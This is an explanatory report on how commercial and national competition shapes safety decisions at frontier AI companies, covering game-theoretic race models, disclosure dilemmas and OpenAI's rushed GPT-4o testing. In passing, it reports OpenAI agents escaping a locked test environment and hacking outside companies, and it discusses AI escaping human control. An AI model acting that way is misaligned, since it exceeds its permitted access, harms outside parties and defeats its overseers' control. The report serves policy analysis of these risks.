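# Competition and Safety in Frontier AI Development, and What Transparency Can Do About It

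## Why competitors might cut safety, and who sees the decisions

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A model is a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text and other data and can then write, reason, produce software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The main American frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 and which makes Claude; Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and the company Elon Musk started as xAI. Their Chinese counterparts include ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Only about a dozen companies in China can still sustain heavy pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, according to a recruiter in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves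 China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Grace, 2023, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*). Their companies have kept building the technology. A common explanation is that each company would take more care if the others did, but competition keeps any of them from going first. This explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for the companies that offer it.

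### What the companies compete for

The most obvious prize is money. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). The company also reported nearly $900 billion in spending commitments. It priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, implying a value above $1.4 trillion, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. OpenAI has also filed confidentially to go public. Commitments this large push companies to move quickly, since a company that delays its next model still has to pay for computing power.

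Talent is scarcer than money. In 2025, reports circulated that Meta was offering top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that Meta was making offers, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus. Pay is lower in China, but researchers change companies there too. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model-building unit within a year, roughly 30 of them for Tencent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned colleagues that more and more recruits come for the money rather than the mission, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

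Governments also expect to benefit from leading in AI. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House promised economic and military benefits to whichever country has the largest AI industry. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements. In one, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match its users'.

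### The collective action problem

In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied this idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI. They argue that testing a system and studying its likely effects take staff and computing power that could have been used to finish sooner, and that finishing first can bring lasting advantages, such as early access to scarce chips and researchers, or customers who find it inconvenient to switch.

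The table shows the problem for two companies, each of which can either develop its next model cautiously or hurry. The numbers are invented. A higher number means a better outcome for that company, judged by everything its leaders care about, including the chance of a disaster.

| | Company B is cautious | Company B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is cautious** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
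| **Company A hurries** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If developer B is cautious, developer A gets a payoff of 6 if it is cautious too and 8 if it hurries, because it reaches the market first. If B hurries, A gets 0 if it is cautious and 2 if it hurries. A therefore does better to hurry whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both hurry and get 2, though each would have got 6 if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a race to the bottom, the same thing happens over time, as each competitor lowers its safety standards because the others do or may.

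Anthropic has told investors that it will not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. This account comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus the company published before selling shares. The prospectus shows what Anthropic has led investors to expect, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do, because its writers want the company to sound like a safe investment. Mowshowitz also thinks it understates Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

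Changing the payoffs can change the result. If courts make a company pay for the harm its haste causes, at an expected cost of 3, hurrying gives A 5 when B is cautious and −1 when B hurries. Caution gives A 6 and 0, so it is better in both cases. With these numbers, any expected penalty above 2 is enough. Askell and colleagues think that liability, regulation and market pressure largely explain why drug companies, which also gain by being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI because many of the people harmed would be neither customers nor users, the harm might be too diffuse to attribute to one company, and a true catastrophe would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

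Customers who demand safety have a similar effect. Suppose 3 units of business move from the hurried company to the cautious one whenever the two behave differently. The lone cautious company now gets 3 instead of 0, its rival gets 5 instead of 8, and caution is again the better choice for both. But this depends on customers knowing which company is cautious. They cannot inspect a neural network for safety any more than an airline passenger can inspect the flight software, and they can learn from accidents only after the accidents happen.

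Reliable knowledge that its rival is holding back is not enough to make a company cautious. On the original numbers, it would still get 8 from hurrying and only 6 from caution. Knowing what a rival does starts to matter when the companies compete repeatedly. If B can see that A hurried, B can hurry next time, and A loses the benefit of B's future caution. If this prospect cuts the value of hurrying alone from 8 to 5, each company prefers to be cautious if the other is, and to hurry if the other hurries. A's choice then depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B being cautious. Caution is worth 6*p* to A and hurrying is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so caution is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. If both companies' estimates are below that, both will hurry, even though both would prefer mutual caution. This is why Askell and colleagues give transparency a large role. A company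 that shows others what it intends and does can raise their confidence in its caution, which can in turn raise its confidence in theirs, though distrust spreads in the same way.

The table leaves out that caution comes in degrees and that a company may cut safety unintentionally because it misjudged a risk. Being first may also be worth less than 8, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no advantage to being first, and describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic cases.

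### Four decisions and what outsiders learn of them

Competition can affect safety through four kinds of decision in particular. One is whether to train a model or continue training it. Senior executives and research leaders normally decide this within budgets that a board approves, and outsiders usually learn of the decision when the finished model is released, if at all. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A rival would want to know about such a pause, and the public account of it rests on Altman's word.

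Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, attracts even less notice. Research and engineering managers can often start it without any announcement. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Anthropic chose when to release both pieces of information, which Axios counts among the disclosures that built pressure for government action.

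The decision to release a model is the most visible of the four. The chief executive usually makes it, with advice from safety staff and sometimes from a board committee. Outsiders can examine the product themselves, and they usually get a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. But they seldom learn how long the testers had, who objected, or whether the company chose the date in response to a competitor's launch.

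Changes to a company's safety policy usually need approval from its top leadership and often involve the board. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will assess and limit severe risks, so outsiders can compare the old text with the new. But outsiders depend on the company to explain why it made a change, as they did when Anthropic dropped a promise to pause.

All four decisions raise the question of who could overrule the executives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value its shares lower for that reason. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. However, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the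 founders hold a special class of shares that lets them largely run the company, and they and the employees can together override the trust. The trust takes control only once enough founders have left.

### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means giving people outside a decision the information they need to judge it. Accountability means that a decision-maker has a duty to answer to someone who can impose consequences. Either can exist without the other. The public may read about a risky decision but have no way to change it, and a board that can dismiss a chief executive may not know about the decisions it would object to.

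Accountability also shapes what companies disclose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is to be expected, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, while others affected by the technology have no comparable claim.

People disagree about whether transparency does much good without accountability. Amodei has proposed that frontier developers admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with access like an employee's, and has compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to end up working for the companies they assess, or hopelessly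 outmatched by them. The history of industry self-regulation gives this argument some support. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants on the industry's behalf. Observers generally rate the nuclear body as more successful, perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can impose real sanctions. The comparison suggests that inspection works better when somebody can act on the findings, though two programmes in very different industries cannot settle the question.

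What a company discloses also matters. Rivals can learn from news about capabilities (what a model can do) how far behind they are and sometimes which approaches to try. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, in September 2024. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release still showed that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. In one mathematical model of AI races, knowing a rival's progress can make the outcome more dangerous. News about safety practice (what tests a company ran, what it found, whether it waited) is the kind that could raise *p* in the calculation above. In practice the two kinds of news overlap, since a full account of a dangerous-capability test also reveals what the model can do.

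### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Many writers describe this competition as an arms race. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares competition between companies, and between armed forces, to the Cold War nuclear build-up, because taking part may benefit each competitor in the short run but leaves everyone worse off.

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, objects to the term "arms race" because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon, and most of its benefits to a nation are likely to come from civilian use. Military spending did not fit the term either. The definition Scharre adopts requires defence budgets to grow by more than 10% a year, against a historical norm of 4 to 5%, but one estimate put AI at about 0.7% of the American defence budget in 2020. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share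 at roughly 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition". CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that the leading companies are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the better measures of who is ahead.

Safety remains a concern despite this, as Scharre says. Armed forces cut corners under pressure even without an arms race. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

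Another reason for doubt is that safety may help developers compete. Business customers want reliable systems, and Arbel and Tokson think the United States could compete by offering the safest and most dependable AI as well as the most capable. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. In the best case, competitors would copy one another's safety practices to win customers and staff, creating a race to the top. This is more convincing for everyday reliability, which customers notice, than for the risk of rare catastrophes, which they mostly cannot see.

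Talk of a race may also help to create one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) treated this rhetoric as a risk separate from any actual race. Each country's effort to get ahead looks like a threat to the other, which then speeds up and confirms the original fear. Companies can also use such talk to oppose regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign, paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that opposed a Californian bill on safety testing by warning that it would let China take the lead. Yet Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to build AI far beyond human ability.

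Grace questions the payoffs themselves. Somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but if advanced AI escapes human control, the winner may be the AI, and hurrying is then a mistake even for a selfish competitor. In a later post, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace separates the question of whether companies are rushing from the question of whether rushing is in their interest. In the table, Grace doubts the 8 for hurrying while a rival is cautious. If the danger is great enough to bring that payoff below 6, a company that trusts its rival to be cautious has no reason to hurry, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. But companies act on the payoffs they believe in, and one whose leaders think the danger is small will still expect a payoff of 8.

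## A mathematical model of a race, and its warning about information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Most of the results are unsurprising. Fiercer rivalry makes a disaster more likely, and extra teams usually do too. But in the model, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about their own capabilities and each other's. If that is right, some kinds of transparency could do harm. Later researchers have confirmed this effect under some conditions and found the opposite under others.

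### The set-up

There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

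Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0 the teams do not care who wins, and when *e* is 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If μ is 10, differences in capability will usually outweigh that, but if μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any team that takes full precautions, however skilled.

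Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They did this for three cases: teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own; teams that know only their own; and teams that know everyone's.

### When no team knows any capability

With no information to tell them apart, all the teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its expected payoff is *s* if it wins and (1 − *e*)*s* if a rival wins, so each extra win is worth *se*, and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The expected loss is ε/*n*, because the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster.

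In equilibrium the two are equal, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions and there is no disaster. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, *s* is 1. With five teams, *s* falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Each of the five teams would win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

### When teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's

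A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if that is smaller. Weak teams take the most risk, because they would probably lose if they were careful. The most capable team still wins, so a disaster becomes likely only when even the best team is weak.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap Δ (delta) between its capability and the runner-up's. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* exceeds Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at full safety if the gap is at least *e*.

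Averaging the winner's risk over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster | Applies when |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(*en*) | μ < *en* |
| Nothing | 0 | μ ≥ *en* |
| Its own capability | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] | μ < *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Its own capability | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] | μ ≥ *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Every team's capability | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | μ < *e* |
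| Every team's capability | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] | μ ≥ *e* |

For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, private information gives 2²/(3 × 2²) = 1/3, and public information gives 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. The next table shows other cases.

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
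| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

In the first row, most of the added danger comes from teams learning their own capability. Learning their rivals' capabilities adds only 8 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues justified including the case of complete ignorance by arguing that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that tests its own models can hardly return to that state, so decisions about disclosure should rest on the comparison between private and public information. The difference in danger between the two ranges from almost nothing with five teams to 15 percentage points with two teams and μ = 4.

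### Why a close rival raises the risk

Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2 have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.6. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the chance of disaster is 10%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that it is only 0.2 ahead and cuts its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. Now suppose the capabilities are 1.4 and 0.2. The leader runs a 30% risk of disaster when it doesn't know how weak its rival is, but takes full precautions when public information shows that it is safely ahead.

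Publishing capabilities therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. Which effect is larger depends on how often each kind of race occurs. With private information, a dangerous race requires every team to be weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. With public information, it requires only that the top two teams be close, and that chance shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ. So public information is more dangerous when capability matters a great deal.

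Armstrong and colleagues themselves report the exception in the last row of the table. When both μ and *e* are low, public information can be safer than private. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, a team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above two-thirds, because it can gain so much by being reckless. If capabilities are public, a lead of only 0.5 is enough for full safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more when capability and enmity are low, and keep their knowledge to themselves when either is high. They add in a footnote that such secrecy could make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

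### What the model leaves out

All the information in this model concerns capability. Teams cannot observe how careful the others are or prove their own caution. The model therefore doesn't cover a company that publishes its safety tests or shows its rivals that it has delayed a release. It supports the narrower claim that telling competitors how close they are to one another can make them take more risks.

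The race also happens only once, and each team sets its safety level permanently, so it cannot become more careful as the danger grows clearer or respond to what a rival did. The model has no regulator, and although Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might agree to take fewer risks, nothing in it would enforce such an agreement. The race itself involves no luck, so the smallest lead in score is enough to win.

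### Adding luck

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changed that last assumption. Its authors had states rather than companies in mind, but kept the structure of the 2013 model for two competitors. A competitor whose score is ahead by *d* now wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 version.

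With μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private when *m* is above about 6, and private information is riskier below that. When a small lead does not settle the race, a competitor gains little by cutting safety, and two rivals who know they are evenly matched both become much more careful. Under private information, the risk comes largely from weak competitors who gamble because they expect to be behind, and these competitors change their behaviour less as luck becomes more important.

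Some historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues do suggest that secrecy can be dangerous. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible evidence of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. Since the Soviet Union had no large lead, truthful evidence would have had to show how few missiles it had. Their example of dangerous openness is the 1957 launch of the satellite Sputnik, which showed the United States that a close rival had moved ahead. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the model, but they were chosen to fit it, and the space race put few people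 at risk.

Nobody has measured *m* for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as researchers become more certain how to reach the goal. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast roughly when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing capabilities will become riskier as developers near the finish. Claims that the finish is near could also increase the risk, even if they are wrong, because competitors who believe them will see more to gain from cutting corners.

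In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk, as they would if both competitors tested or released dangerous systems along the way. Each competitor then invests less in safety, because it receives only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version may fit AI better than the original, because frontier developers release models throughout the race.

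Whether a close rival is more dangerous than a distant one can depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a version of this research as finding that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain that makes use of a gap. The leader shares other discoveries with the laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue the dangerous technology. Both sides can sometimes do better by keeping this bargain than by breaking it, even with nobody to enforce it.

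### When a regulator should step in

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when regulating a race would help. In its model, companies advance in rounds towards a large final prize. A company that ignores safety moves *v* times as fast, but with probability *r* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, companies copy the strategies that earn the most.

Suppose the prize is near and so large that it outweighs everything the companies earn on the way. If every company ignores safety, the prize arrives *v* times sooner, but the winner keeps it with probability only 1 − *r*. The companies as a group do better if they are all cautious when *v*(1 − *r*) is below 1, which is the same as *r* > 1 − 1/*v*.

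An individual company faces different incentives. A careful company gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a reckless one, so it averages a quarter of the prize against an even mix of the two. A reckless company gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a reckless one, so it averages three-quarters against the same mix, which must then be multiplied by *v*(1 − *r*). Caution therefore spreads on its own only when *r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

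If recklessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, companies choose caution on their own. Between the two, they would all be better off being cautious but end up reckless, so regulation helps. Han and colleagues conclude that below 0.33, regulation would do harm by slowing development that is worth the risk.

That last conclusion is too favorable to the companies, because it is based only on their own gains and losses. Han and colleagues did test a version in which a disaster also hurts the other competitors, and the results held. But most of the people an AI disaster would harm are not competitors. Counting them would lower the risk at which regulation becomes worthwhile.

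The model also includes a simple form of transparency about safety practice. In each round, an outsider may discover that a company is ignoring safety, in which case the company loses that round's earnings. Exposure restrains a company only if this penalty is large compared with what it gains by winning. When the prize is near, one round's earnings are trivial beside it, so exposure has little effect. With *v* = 1.5 and a 60% risk of a setback, recklessness still dominates even if the chance of discovery is 50% in every round. In a long race, steady earnings matter more, and a high chance of discovery makes recklessness rare.

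### When the race goes on

Askell and colleagues agree with the 2013 model that cooperation is harder when the frontrunners are close together. They cite one attempt to address this, OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. AGI usually means AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. But Askell and colleagues also point out that AI development may have no finish line, only a continuing struggle to stay ahead. In that case, a company that hurries has to consider how its rival will respond, as in the repeated version of the payoff table.

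Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled a continuing race and nearly reversed the 2013 warning. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research and institutions advance at a constant fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research and institutions can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's capability rises. Pacing means that both firms advance at the same speed as safety.

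If both firms race instead of pacing, the growth of their profits rises by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the disaster rate is lower than that, they race, and no threat or promise will make them pace for good. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α. If the disaster rate is higher than (1 − *g*)α, a firm gains by slowing down for at least a while, even against a rival that never does. If the rate is between these two values, each firm will do what the other does.

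In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The risk is equivalent to a constant disaster rate of 0.9. Two evenly matched firms would each get a payoff of 0.400 from pacing and 0.345 from racing. But a leader that slows down for a time while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, so it prefers to race as well.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's new models only when they are deployed, so it notices cheating after a delay. During that delay the rival can race in secret and build a lead that the firm can never close. With the numbers above, and a constant disaster rate of 0.9 once the firms outrun safety, their formula gives cheating a payoff of 0.345 if it is noticed at once, 0.382 if the delay is 0.3 units of time, and 0.410 if the delay is 1 unit. A unit is the time a firm at full speed needs to add one unit of capability.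 Continuing to pace has a payoff of 0.400, and pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds about 0.6 units.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, revealing capabilities helps because a firm that expects its rival to notice quickly has less to gain by breaking away. In the 2013 model, nobody had a later chance to respond, so discovering that a rival was close could only tempt a team to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay before rivals notice by letting embedded evaluators follow their internal progress, and they mention METR, an organisation that assesses frontier models. Transparency makes restraint possible in their model, but racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is. Two firms that each expect the other to race will still race, even when they can see each other's progress.

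*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the risk is high compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If neither can reliably see whether the other has stopped, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give up first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, a competitor loses by coming second, and a disaster hurts both competitors whoever causes it. The harm from a disaster therefore doesn't affect the choice between deploying first and deploying second, and both deploy early however terrible the disaster would be. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is largely about whether holding back makes the disaster less likely. It doesn't if the rival will deploy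 regardless, but it may if the rival can see that a competitor is holding back and has reason to do the same.

Armstrong and colleagues advised encouraging mergers to reduce the number of teams, but other recent models complicate that advice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) supports it, crediting Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors with showing that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed. But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that consolidation helps only in some circumstances. In their model, companies in a market above a critical size race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the market is above or below that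 size. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can also cause delay, because a company may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense.

### When a safety warning is also news of progress

In all these models, the rules of the game determine what competitors know, whereas real companies choose what to disclose. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability in its own AI. A public warning would let others defend themselves, for example by fixing vulnerable software. But it would also suggest to a rival that the laboratory had made progress, and the rival might start its next training run sooner.

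Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's main example, advanced laboratories report 18% of their dangerous findings, while others report 28%. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

Even so, Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reward for issuing them is a lower chance of that accident. Such a laboratory will issue a warning only when the protection outweighs the added danger from its rival. Other rewards, such as good publicity or a subsidy, weaken this guarantee. In the example, the chance of an accident before any warnings is 3.6%. Warnings lower it by 0.020 percentage points with no outside reward and by 0.039 points with the best possible reward, but raise it by 0.077 points with a very large reward. The guarantee also fails if a warning protects the laboratory's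 own users while its rival's haste endangers other people.

The risk falls further if the laboratory can also report privately to those who need to act. With the reward used in the main example, it falls by 0.159 points, compared with 0.024 points with public warnings alone. The rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Ding invented these numbers, so their exact size means little. The improvement also depends on the private reports never reaching the rival.

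The evidence that real companies react this way is thin. OpenAI has reported that it began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that others had made a breakthrough. That shows how quickly news of progress can redirect a rival, though the project did not require anyone to cut safety. Ding also discusses Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, but acknowledges that nobody can tell from public records whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule.

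### What people do in simulated races

Mathematical models usually assume that competitors calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people behaved in an experimental race. Participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, with the maximum risk set at one of three levels. The experimenters wanted to know whether people responded mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. They found that falling behind drove people to choose unsafe development.

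*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the rules of the two-player game. In each round, a player earns 1 if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Unsafe development therefore always earns a player more within a round. At the end, however, the winner may suffer a setback, with a probability that depends on how often that player chose the unsafe option. The loser faces no such risk, and nobody outside the game is harmed. The game is therefore a better test of how people respond to competition than of how they treat dangers to others.

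The finding gives the 2013 warning some support, since people can react to being behind only if they know they are. A direct test would compare pairs who could see each other's progress with pairs who could not. Language models playing the same game tended towards more extreme strategies than people did, so the models are a poor substitute for human players.

*Intelligence Rising*, a set of role-playing games about the future of AI, allows for much more complicated behaviour. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) designed the games with colleagues at Oxford and Wichita State. Decision-makers use them to test their assumptions about how AI might develop. There are five versions, including an online role-play, a tabletop role-play and an educational board game.

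After 43 games over four years, three senior facilitators answered structured questions about what they had seen. They reported that races between the players were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and governments were hard to align. These findings fit the models, but the evidence is weak because it consists of the facilitators' impressions, and the games' designers had already decided which technologies the players could build and how dangerous they would be.

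## Release decisions under deadline, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies run their final safety tests when a model is otherwise ready to sell and a rival may be about to launch a better one. Their release decisions are therefore a good place to look for evidence that competition makes them less careful. OpenAI hurried the tests of one model in 2024 and called off the release of another in 2026. In 2025 Google and xAI launched models weeks before publishing safety documents for them. The dates are well established, but the companies' reasons are mostly inferred.

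### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the first big test of the company's new safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the framework's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party.

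A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team said the team had realised in April that time would be tight, and had agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that it would have little time. The team member said a week had been enough, but the timing had been "squeezed" and OpenAI should not do it again.

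Both sides agree that the tests took a week and that the schedule was tight, but they disagree about whether the schedule made the tests worse. The fallback plan was a real safeguard, because OpenAI could still have launched, with a somewhat worse product, if the results had been bad. But it could protect only against problems that a week of testing would reveal. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass and were dismayed because the company treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

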